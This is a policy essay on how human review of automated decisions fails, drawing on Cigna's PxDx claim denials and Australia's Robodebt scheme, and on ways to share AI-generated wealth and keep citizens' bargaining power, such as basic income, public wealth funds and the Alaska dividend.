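Many American states expect an insurance company's doctor to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that, according to internal records, doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

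Cigna's PxDx system checked each test or procedure against a list of diagnoses for which the company would cover it. Claims that did not match went to a doctor for denial. Former employees said that doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

Automation bias cannot explain this, because the doctors never saw any evidence that might have contradicted the software. Cigna had designed the process so that they did not have to look. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said reviewing each claim manually would mean hiring many more medical directors. In a later ProPublica report, three former medical directors said they took a monthly dashboard comparing doctors' output to mean that Cigna valued speed.

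Cigna called the original reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews happen after treatment, so they never stop anyone from receiving care.

Policyholders sued, and Cigna argued that it had complied with its own health plans because doctors used the system. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the judge rejected a reading of the plans that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was ruling only on whether the case could go ahead. In its reply to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The court has set the trial for 30 November 2027, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), more than four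 years after the lawsuit began.

A Cigna doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month. Madeleine Clare Elish described the risk to people in this position in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that when an automated system fails, the person closest to it may take the blame, even if that person had little control over what went wrong. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A law that requires a named decision-maker could create more of these positions if it does not also give that person time and power.

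### What happened when Australia removed the reviewers

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, the government removed most of the human checking. The royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes the change. Welfare officials had long compared what people said they earned with what employers told the tax office. Before Robodebt, a mismatch was only a reason to investigate. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact pay records. Officers handled about 20,000 such cases a year.

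Under Robodebt, which ministers approved in 2015, software compared the records and asked people to explain any mismatch online. If they did not, it spread the pay an employer had reported evenly across the fortnights of the period, often a whole year. It then raised a debt for every fortnight in which this average exceeded what a person could earn without losing benefits. For example, if someone claimed benefits for six months without work and then earned A$26,000 in the other six, the software could count them as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and demand back benefits they had been entitled to.

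From September 2016 the scheme sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had previously handled in a year. By late January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaging against 76% of the people who had gone through the online system. Officials had left the compliance division's telephone number off the notices so that people would have to respond online.

Robodebt is good evidence that ordinary, unhurried checking by officials has value. But many people reviewed the scheme later and failed to stop it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, accepted the departments' assurances. Tribunal members did overturn individual debts because an average could not prove what anyone had earned. The department corrected those cases but ignored the reasoning and continued the scheme, which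 was easier because nobody published the rulings. It did not stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, after two people had taken it to the Federal Court.

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.75 billion. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The royal commission blamed ministers and departments rather than front-line staff, and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The NACC found serious corrupt conduct by two of them, according to the Australian Government's *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*.

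### How caseload turns into errors

Green, in an interview that Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes, observed that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an AI system recommends a decision on each benefit claim and a reviewer has six hours a day to check its recommendations. The reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that they correct. Then:

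*errors that survive = number of cases × AI's error rate × (1 − catch rate)*

Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases. A reviewer with 120 cases a day has three minutes for each and catches half of the errors. If the agency doubles the caseload, the reviewer has 90 seconds per case and catches only a quarter.

| | 120 cases a day | 240 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 180 seconds | 90 seconds |
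| Wrong recommendations | 12 | 24 |
| Catch rate (assumed) | 50% | 25% |
| Errors that survive | 6 | 18 |

The caseload doubles, but the number of errors that get past the reviewer triples, because the reviewer sees more mistakes and misses a larger share of them. The agency can still report that a person checked every claim. The size of the drop in the catch rate is a guess, but the rates themselves are not too pessimistic. The radiologists resisted between about 20% and 46% of the wrong suggestions, even though they were specialists who had the scan in front of them.

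A better AI would make fewer errors, but it could also make reviewers less careful. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed one person who checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. If the AI's error rate fell to 5% and reviewers still caught 25% of errors, a reviewer who handled 240 cases in a day would change the outcome for three people and miss nine errors.

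### What could make review better

The best-supported improvement is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. Psychologists call such techniques cognitive forcing, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a research summary, reports that they reduce over-reliance. Explanations are less dependable because they can make people trust the AI more even when it is wrong, and they help mainly when checking an answer is much easier than working it out. This is a problem for laws that rely on giving reviewers an explanation.

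Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's opinion saves almost no labour. A bank that wants AI in order to employ fewer loan officers gains little if each of them still has to work through the whole file. It is also unclear how much the order affects accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) mentions a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

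A minimum time per case, or time floor, is easier to enforce because software can record how long a file stays open. The case for time floors rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. At three minutes each, Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken 15,000 hours instead of 100, and batch signing would have been impossible. But a bored reviewer can open a file and look at a phone until the three minutes are up, so a floor probably works best together with some test of attention.

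An auditor could run that test by slipping files with known mistakes into reviewers' work and measuring how many they catch. Airport security services already insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. Planted errors might also make reviewers more attentive. One interviewee said that finding an article the AI had made up "snapped me out of it", though Dissanayake and colleagues could not tell whether such effects last. The agency would have to make sure that a planted refusal never reached a real claimant, and vary the errors so that staff did not learn to recognise them.

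None of this helps if the rule behind the decisions is wrong. A reviewer who keeps finding the same fault needs a way to stop the system. Robodebt's tribunals could not do this in practice, because each ruling settled only one person's debt. The organisation's own staff probably should not be the only people with this power, given how the professionals in the European experiment ranked their employer's interests. An outside body with access to the records would have less of a conflict of interest. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, and that departments publish their rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. In March 2026 the government was still working on the legal framework and on auditing, according to BTW Media.

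Reviewers also rarely learn whether they were right. The professionals in the European study complained about this, and the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences are testing a related idea, telling doctors how accurate the model generally is and showing them a colour-coded confidence level for each case. The trial, with 50 planned participants, was still recruiting in March 2026, according to DecenTrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

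### Would people be safer with fewer reviewers?

If review is this unreliable, an accurate system with strong audits and easy appeals might protect people better than an official who checks every case. Medical evidence gives this argument some support. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, though now badly out of date, scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In the 2026 trial, too, doctors working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

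Reviewers can even make an accurate system worse. Return to the 120 claims and suppose the AI is wrong in only 1% of them. A reviewer who catches half of its errors rescues about three people in a five-day week. If the same reviewer wrongly overrules 2% of the correct recommendations, they create about 12 new errors in that week. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

*AI's error rate × catch rate > (1 − AI's error rate) × rate of wrong overrides*

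and this becomes harder to satisfy as AI improves. The comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad, however. If people review only refusals, a wrong override gives someone a benefit they should not have had, which is usually a smaller harm than leaving a person without money for rent. Review of refusals can therefore be worth having even when it adds errors overall.

Audits can also find things that a reviewer cannot. In the European experiment, professionals could see on their screens that the generic AI gave men better grades, but only a comparison of thousands of choices could show how far this had shifted their decisions. Green would rely less on individual overseers. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that any human oversight will work. The public would then get a chance to review and approve the plan.

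*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that people who review only a system's overall performance can cover a great many cases but learn of harm to individuals late. Appeals are supposed to protect those individuals, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, did appeal over a $350 blood test. He was refused a second time and won only after an outside review, seven months after the test. Appeals would need to be much easier than this to replace checks made in advance.

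Accuracy is also a poor guide where no correct answer exists. Researchers can look up the diagnosis for a written medical case, but whether a claimant had a good enough reason for missing an appointment depends on how strict a society wants to be, which someone has to decide.

If audits and appeals replaced case-by-case review, that choice would pass from thousands of officials to the few people who set the system's targets and inspect its results. If a parliament sets those targets in public and an independent auditor can halt the system, citizens may keep more explicit influence over the rules than reviewers with 90 seconds per file gave them. But they would still lose some of the implicit influence they have because a government needs many people to carry out its decisions. For example, Robodebt's automated system could raise a debt without involving a compliance officer, who could previously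 look into a doubtful debt before raising it.

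## Sharing the wealth that AI produces

Most people get their share of what an economy produces through wages. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of American output has gone to pay for labour for more than a century. If AI does the work, much of that money will go to whoever owns the AI, unless governments or the owners pass some of it on. An official replaced by an AI that decides benefit claims, for example, would lose a salary as well as a say in the decisions.

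### Taxes that pay for a basic income

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei says he would first try to slow job losses, for instance with wage insurance, and treats a basic income as a later step. If AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, he expects a significant part of the workforce to need long-term income support. Governments could fund a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax, though he gives no rates or amounts. He thinks very fast growth would make sharing easier, because there would be much more to tax and less reason to fear that taxes would stifle growth.

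OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which the company calls "early and exploratory", contains a longer list. The Next Web (2026) reports that it includes taxes on automated labour. OpenAI also suggests corporate taxes on AI earnings and higher capital gains taxes for top earners, according to The Decoder.

A tax on AI revenue is hard to avoid, but companies that are losing money have to pay it too. A tax on profit spares them, but firms can lower it by booking their profit in countries with lower rates. Capital gains tax is normally due only when someone sells an asset for more than it cost, so a founder whose shares have risen by $10 billion owes nothing until they sell, and can borrow against the shares in the meantime. A tax on automated labour needs a rule for what counts as automation. If a clinic's software books appointments that two receptionists used to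 book, officials have to decide whether to tax the clinic for two receptionists, and for how many years.

Whichever tax a government chooses, the money usually goes into its general budget. A basic income then competes with defence and health care for funding every year, and a new majority can cut it.

### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund that owned part of the AI industry could pay every citizen a dividend or leave the returns with the state. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes OpenAI's proposal for such a fund, which would give everyone a stake, "including those not invested in financial markets". AI companies would supply part of the starting money. Anthropic has made a similar proposal for national funds "with stakes in A.I.", according to *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from the office of Senator Bernie Sanders.

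Sanders's own bill would go much further. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the stock of the largest American AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* gives the threshold as $200 million in annual AI sales. The bill's definition of AI covers data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as AI services. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI business.

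A seven-member commission would manage the shares and vote them to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion. A 5% annual dividend would come to $350 billion, or slightly over $1,000 for each of about 340 million people.

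To support that payment, the companies would have to pay dividends worth 5% of their market value every year, which few fast-growing technology firms do. Otherwise the fund would have to sell shares. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares each year, its half of each company would shrink to about a quarter after 14 years, and the commission's voting power would shrink with it. Beyond a certain point, the fund could not both pay people and control the companies, as Sanders wants it to.

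The Trump administration likes the general idea but has been vaguer about the details. In June 2026 Trump spoke of making the public a partner in the AI companies, saying "It would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). The government already had stakes in Intel and IBM. But there was no legal mechanism for giving citizens equity in AI firms, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). Vice President JD Vance prefers giving people a stake from the start ("pre-distribution") to handing out cash, according to *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* (Tom's Hardware).

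A government can own shares without passing the income on to the public. Income from the government's existing holdings goes back to the government with no set use, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) points out, and no current programme would direct AI income to people who lose their jobs. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, asks what an AI fund would be for. Norway's oil fund helps support a welfare state, while Alaska's sends residents a cheque of around $1,000 a year. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne (2026), in *A Piece of the Machine*, has called for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build the machines as well as share the wealth.

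### Capital accounts and company pledges

Universal capital accounts would give each person investments in their own name. Amodei mentions the idea without developing it. The nearest American example is the "Trump account", which Congress created in a July 2025 tax law. The government puts $1,000 into an account for each citizen born between 2025 and 2028. The money goes into funds that track American shares, and the child generally cannot withdraw it before turning 18. At a 7% annual return, the $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 by then. An account meant to replace wages would need several hundred times as much, and adults would need one too.

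The last approach relies on the companies themselves. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that AI developers sign a binding promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits, for example those above 1% of the world's economic output (now more than $1 trillion a year). A company gives up little by signing, because it will probably never earn that much. But the promise matters only if it does, and by then the company would be richer than most governments and have a great deal to gain from breaking it.

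No leading company seems to have made quite this promise. The closest recent idea came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who suggested that leading AI companies each give the US government 5% of their equity, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). A commentary in The Fulcrum objects that this would be a single injection of money that would be finished after ten years, whereas Norway's fund replenishes itself. It suggests that the government instead keep issuing ten-year bonds and invest the proceeds. That works only if the investments earn more than the interest on the bonds.

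| Instrument | Source of the money | Who controls it | What each person gets | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax-funded basic income | AI revenue, profit or capital gains | Legislature | A regular payment | A vote on the annual budget |
| Public wealth fund | Shares in AI or other companies | Trustees or a commission, under rules set by politicians | A dividend or public services | A law that diverts the returns or spends the fund |
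| Universal capital account | Investments in the person's own name | The owner, within limits | Returns, and eventually the capital | The owner sells, or the state confiscates |
| Windfall pledge | Very large company profits | The company or a foundation | Whatever the pledge specifies | The company breaks or renegotiates it |

### What a 20% levy would pay

Suppose a government takes 20% of $3 trillion in yearly AI profit and divides it equally among 260 million adults, roughly the number in the United States:

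*0.20 × $3 trillion ÷ 260 million ≈ $2,300 each per year*

That is a little over $190 a month. The $3 trillion assumption is very generous, since all American companies together now make around $4 trillion a year in profit.

| What changes | Payment per person |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $2,300 |
| The levy doubles to 40% and profit stays the same | $4,600 |
| Companies move a third of the profit out of reach | $1,500 |
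| Children receive equal shares too (340 million people) | $1,800 |
| Half the money goes to replace lost taxes on wages | $1,150 |
| AI profit is ten times larger | $23,000 |

The loss of other taxes could easily matter most in the early years. The federal government collected about $4.4 trillion in personal income and payroll taxes in the 2025 financial year, mostly from people who work. If job losses cut that by 14%, the government would need the whole levy to keep existing programmes running. The levy is also small compared with wages. If workers receive 60% of an economy of about $30 trillion, they earn around $18 trillion a year, 30 times what the levy raises.

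If AI profit doubled every year, as the economy does in the AI Futures Project's slowed-down scenario, the levy's payment would rise from $2,300 to about $37,000 per adult after four years. People would get that increase if the law promised them 20% of AI profit, but not if it promised a fixed $2,300, even though the economy would be 16 times as large.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has the longest record of paying a dividend to everyone. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties, mostly from oil, into a Permanent Fund. The state has paid residents a dividend every year since 1982. The 2023 dividend was $1,312 per person, including children, according to Fortune (2024).

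The payments do not seem to have stopped people working. In a 2022 paper, the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states that had closely resembled it before the payments began. They found no overall effect on employment, though the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Employment probably held steady partly because Alaskans spent much of the money locally, which created jobs and made up for anyone who chose to work less. This spending would create fewer jobs if shops and restaurants could meet the extra demand with AI.

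Alaska's dividend proved less politically secure than it had looked for decades. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80% of voters opposed spending some of the fund's earnings on government. But after the oil price collapsed, Governor Bill Walker faced a large deficit, and in 2016 he vetoed about half the money for the dividend. Residents got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator and two former senators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them because the constitution protects the fund's capital but not the payment, which legislators must approve each year like other spending.

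In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full dividend, but the legislature still has not gone back to the old formula. That formula would have paid around $3,800 in 2025. The actual dividend was $1,000, the same dollar amount as in 1982, although prices had more than tripled. Legislators had reasons to pay less, since the money also funds schools and Alaska has no state income tax. But if a popular payment can shrink this much in a working democracy, where the government still needs its citizens, the designers of a new AI dividend should not rely on popularity alone to protect it.

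### What cash trials can and cannot show

One of the largest American trials, partly funded by Altman, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. Another 2,000 people received $50 a month for comparison. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payments reduced the share of people in the labour market by two percentage points, and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Recipients mostly used the freed time for leisure. In a separate paper, the team found little change in recipients' political attitudes or participation, which is slight evidence against the hope that income alone makes people more influential.

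A far bigger trial in Kenya, run with the charity GiveDirectly, covers 195 villages. In some of them, every adult is to receive about $0.75 a day for 12 years. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2023 that after about two years recipients were not working less overall. Many had moved from wage work to running small businesses.

These trials answer the common objection that people will stop working if someone gives them money. The fear about AI is instead that employers will stop needing people, and that someone will then have to keep paying them. The recipients in Texas could look for a job when the payments ended. They also lived among millions of people who worked, paid tax and bought things, so 1,000 grants could not change wages, prices or how much the government depended on its citizens. No trial of this kind can reproduce a society without work, and even Alaska funds its dividend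 from investments in companies that employ people.

Retired people are a closer comparison in one respect. Sterri observes in *AI and the Transition Paradox* that many of them already live on a kind of basic income and report being happier than people of working age. He suspects they are happier because nobody expects them to work. This somewhat eases worries about boredom and status, but it doesn't settle who would hold power.

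### Dependence on the state

Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution can protect people's incomes while weakening their political position, which they call shifting the burden. A government that gets its revenue from AI no longer depends on its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. If it also pays their incomes, they depend on it, which gives it economic leverage over them.

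A wage protects people in a way that a state payment does not, because a journalist who offends one employer can look for another. If a single agency paid everyone's income, a government could delay payments to people who took part in a banned protest, or require "responsible conduct" and let officials decide what that means. Cutting off a few people would be enough to make others careful. People in some oil-rich states already live with a mild version of this arrangement.

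A reasonable reply is that voters would keep their power. Parliaments collect taxes under threat of force, so they need not rely on companies' goodwill, and an elected government that cut the dividend could lose office. Pensioners in rich democracies depend heavily on the state, yet they are still among the voters politicians fear most. This only partly reassures me, because pensioners live among workers the state depends on, and those workers expect to draw pensions one day. But the comparison does show that people can depend on a payment without being politically weak, as long as elections work. The shifted-burden argument is strongest where other checks are already failing.

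### Whether owners keep control

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge disputes the idea that ownership is safer than a benefit because owners collect their returns by right. His main parallel is the landowning aristocracy, which held most of Europe's capital and political power when the Industrial Revolution began. The new industries needed huge investments, which should have put the landowners in an ideal position, but within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players or irrelevant.

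Millidge gives several reasons. The valuable kind of capital changed from farmland to factories, and people who managed one well often misjudged the other. Landowners could not buy a share of all the growth, because most of it came from new firms, many of which expanded out of their own profits and never needed outside money. They also could not charge industrialists the full value of a site, because only the industrialists knew what a factory there would earn. Some of the new wealth therefore always went to newcomers, who reinvested it.

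Even a small leak adds up when an economy grows quickly. Suppose people own everything at the start, and each time total wealth doubles, a fixed fraction of the new wealth that their capital would have earned goes to AI systems instead:

*human share after n doublings = (1 − leak ÷ 2)ⁿ*

With a leak of 1%, people still own about 95% of all wealth after ten doublings. With 10% they own 60%, and with 50% they own less than 6%. Millidge thinks that established owners today probably capture less than half of new value, so a 50% leak is not absurd. Even in that case, total wealth would have grown about a thousandfold, and people would be nearly 60 times richer than at the start. Their disempowerment would be purely relative. Millidge likewise expects people to live much better while their share of the economy shrinks, and he expects their political power to outlast their economic power.

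His last reason applies even if nothing leaks. Shareholders rarely control the companies they own, because managers know and care far more about each decision. If AI systems ran the companies, this gap would widen, and people could lose practical control long before they lost legal ownership. A seven-member commission with half the votes in every large AI company would have the same problem.

Readers raised objections when Millidge reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong as *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another answered that this counts only the families that survived, and that most of the old landowning class has disappeared. A stronger objection is that if AI systems faithfully served their owners, there would be no disloyal managers and no gap in knowledge to exploit. The aristocrats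 would have been in a similar position if their share of the industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them. Christiano makes a related argument in *Machine intelligence and capital*, that people can own and control machines, land and ideas in a way that they cannot own workers, so owners may keep more of what their capital produces once labour stops mattering.

These replies depend on AI that reliably does what its owner wants, and they help some owners much more than others. An AI system that faithfully served a public wealth fund would follow the fund's managers, and citizens would still have to make the managers listen. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that AI which replaces labour will make existing powers more effective and entrenched, while giving society less reason to care about people. Both this warning and Millidge's argument can be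 true, because a family that owns a data centre may gain power while a family with a $2,300 dividend loses it.

AI systems cannot own property today, so wealth could leak to them only if legislators changed that or companies became human-owned in name only. Millidge proposes preventing AI systems that can replicate, trade and support themselves independently.

### Ways to protect the payments

Giving people shares of their own would make the money harder to take away. In 1960 the US Supreme Court held that workers have no accrued property right in Social Security, the federal pension, so Congress can change it. The US Constitution would require the government to compensate people if it seized their shares. But people can sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a privatisation voucher, and many people who needed cash sold theirs cheaply to buyers who ended up controlling large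 companies.

A ban on selling would help, although small accounts might still fall behind. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* recounts Thomas Piketty's finding that large fortunes tend to grow faster, because the rich save more and can pay for better investment managers. For example, the biggest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. Pooling everyone's accounts in one large fund would give small owners the same advantage, but it would also put a few managers in charge of all the shareholder votes, leaving the owners with income but little influence over the companies.

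A constitutional guarantee takes longer to undo than an ordinary law, but Alaska shows that it has to cover the payments to citizens as well as the fund's capital. A sensible clause would guarantee citizens a percentage of the fund's average value over several years, because a fixed sum could drain the fund after a crash. Judges would still have to apply the clause and officials would have to obey them, so the question remains why a government that does not need its citizens would comply.

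Independent trustees can keep politicians from spending the money or using it to punish opponents. Their independence depends a good deal on who appoints them. Alaska's governor appoints the six trustees of the company that manages the state's Permanent Fund. In 2021 the trustees dismissed its chief executive, Angela Rodell. She called this political retribution for opposing larger withdrawals from the fund, while the board's chair attributed it to a loss of trust. One politician would find it harder to replace citizens chosen by lot, or trustees who serve long terms and are appointed by several bodies.

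A fund that holds mainly AI shares has a conflict of interest that no trustee can remove. If the government makes AI companies slow down, their shares and everyone's dividend may fall. Zuckerman suggests that the companies offering stakes may be seeking insurance against regulation. The conflict is awkward for gradualists, because a dividend meant to make a slow transition fairer would give every voter a financial reason to speed it up. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but under his bill larger payments would depend on the companies continuing to grow. The fund could ease the conflict by gradually swapping its AI shares for a broad mix of investments, but the public would then lose its votes in the AI companies.

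Vance has talked about a different kind of stake. He called labour unions "a very important model" and wanted affected workers to have a seat at the table, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*. Such a seat could give people some say as well as an income, provided the company cannot ignore whoever holds it.

These protections become harder to win as AI replaces more workers, which Sterri calls the transition paradox. He notes that governments taxed capital and land only lightly even when organised labour was strongest. There is public support to build on. Tilo (2026) reported in July, in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, that most Americans wanted AI firms to hand over half their stock. Those Americans can still strike, and most still pay the taxes their government depends on.

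## Keeping citizens' power to refuse and to bargain

In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers closed US ports on the East and Gulf coasts for three days. Shipping companies had nobody else to unload the ships, and agreed to raise pay by about 62% over six years. An AI dividend would give people no comparable power, because a government loses nothing when someone refuses a payment.

The strength of people's bargaining leverage is the cost that a refusal imposes, after the other side has found whatever replacements it can:

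*cost of a refusal = value of what people withhold − value of the replacements*

AI can remove most of a group's leverage before it can do all of the group's work. Suppose a strike closes a port that earns $10 million a day. The owner loses all of that and will concede a lot to end the strike. If automated cranes can move 90% of the cargo without the strikers, the owner loses only $1 million a day, while the workers still lose all their pay and will probably give in first.

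### What people can withhold

Workers have the most leverage when they are hard to replace. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) give the example of Silicon Valley, where companies offered programmers stock options, free meals and a laundry service, though they note that this was truer before AI learned to program. According to Amodei, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies by June 2026. Physical work may keep its value for longer, until robots improve. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the case of some optimists, who expect new jobs to appear, as they did after tractors replaced farm labourers. If they are right, workers will keep much of their leverage. A preference for human service is a weaker protection. Drago and Laine argue that parents may always prefer a human teacher, but somebody also needs a reason to fund the school.

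Few people can withhold income tax, because employers deduct it from their wages. Taxpayers' leverage is mostly indirect. A government that relies on taxes from workers loses money when they are sick or badly educated, or when they leave the country. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of it in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A government that got similar shares from AI companies as these two get from oil would have less reason to invest in its people.

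Soldiers, police officers and clerks have leverage because they can refuse to carry out orders. AI threatens this leverage as much as any other kind, but a law can protect it more easily because the state is the employer and can decide to keep hiring people.

Household spending makes up about two-thirds of the American economy, so a boycott can hurt companies. This is the only kind of leverage a dividend could preserve, as long as companies still want households' money. Drago and Laine expect that as AI companies increasingly sell to each other and to governments, cafés and marketing firms will matter less and landowners and energy companies will prosper.

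Citizens may keep the legal right to vote even if nobody needs their labour, but AI makes it cheaper to change their minds. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority approval for its policies and can pay to shift public opinion. A single elite has reason to keep the public divided, because it can win a majority for its next policy by persuading relatively few people. Two competing elites may instead try to unite the public around a view that the next government would find hard to change. These are results from a model, but in either case a vote constrains a government less if the government can cheaply change what voters want.

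Citizens may even have gained leverage in one area, because AI companies need land, electricity and building permits, and local residents can oppose all three. Amodei regards hostility to data centres mainly as an outlet for wider economic fears. Yet Anthropic has pledged to cover the increases in electricity prices that its data centres cause, which suggests that local opposition already costs companies money. This leverage is limited because a company can often build somewhere else.

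### Why elites gave people the vote

Britain extended the right to vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% by 1927, and much of the new spending helped the poor. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich elite gave power to people who would tax it because it feared revolution. They argue that promises of money could not have prevented one, because the poor had no reason to believe that the payments would continue.

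Invented figures show how the model works. A poor household earns 40 a year. The highest workable tax, shared out equally, would raise this to 64. A revolution would destroy much of the country's wealth, but the household's share of the rest would give it 50 a year. It would therefore revolt rather than stay at 40, but it would prefer to have the vote, which would bring it the 64.

The rich could pay the 64 and keep power. But the poor can threaten revolution only in some years, and the rich will stop paying in the others. Let *q* be the chance that a revolution is possible in any given year, and suppose the household values each year at 90% of the one before. Then the promise is worth, as a yearly average,

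*0.1 × 64 + 0.9 × (40 + 24q)*

If the threat returns in one year out of five, the promise is worth about 47, less than the 50 from a revolution, so the rich have to concede the vote. If it returns every second year, the promise is worth about 53 and temporary payments are enough. Oddly, well-organised workers are therefore less likely to win the vote in the model, because they can threaten the elite often. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) notes that Bismarck, the German chancellor, introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning that party.

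The historical evidence for the theory is fairly good. Aidt and Jensen, in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened a government was. This measure is better than counting riots at home, which a reform might itself have provoked or calmed. They found strong support for the theory in Europe between 1820 and 1938, along with some evidence that wars led to wider voting rights. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably contributed too, especially to votes for women.

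Now suppose that drones and surveillance mean the household could gain only 30 from a revolution, instead of 50. It will no longer revolt even if it gets nothing, so the rich need not offer it money or votes. Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that nobody can take the vote away again, because people are hard to exclude once they have formed parties. Kulveit and colleagues expect excluding them to become easier as people contribute less in taxes and work. An AI-run state might also detect and stop challenges long before they became serious.

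### The intelligence curse

A rentier state gets most of its money from outside income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens. Many such states neglect their people, which economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine argue that AI will create an "intelligence curse" by giving governments and companies a source of wealth that does not depend on people's work. They expect it to be worse than the resource curse because AI could also replace the people whom oil states still employ to run the wells, the army and the ministries. Oil states also have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out, whereas AI does not run out.

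Even so, outside income does not determine how well people live. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both states earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler throughout. Oman expanded its public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats the rulers faced, because a ruler who fears revolt has a reason to build clinics.

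Drago and Laine doubt that this would help people under an autocrat with advanced AI. The ruler could return to repression once the danger had passed, could spot nearly every serious threat in advance, and might have drones that no armed uprising could defeat. They conclude that escaping the curse probably requires democracy.

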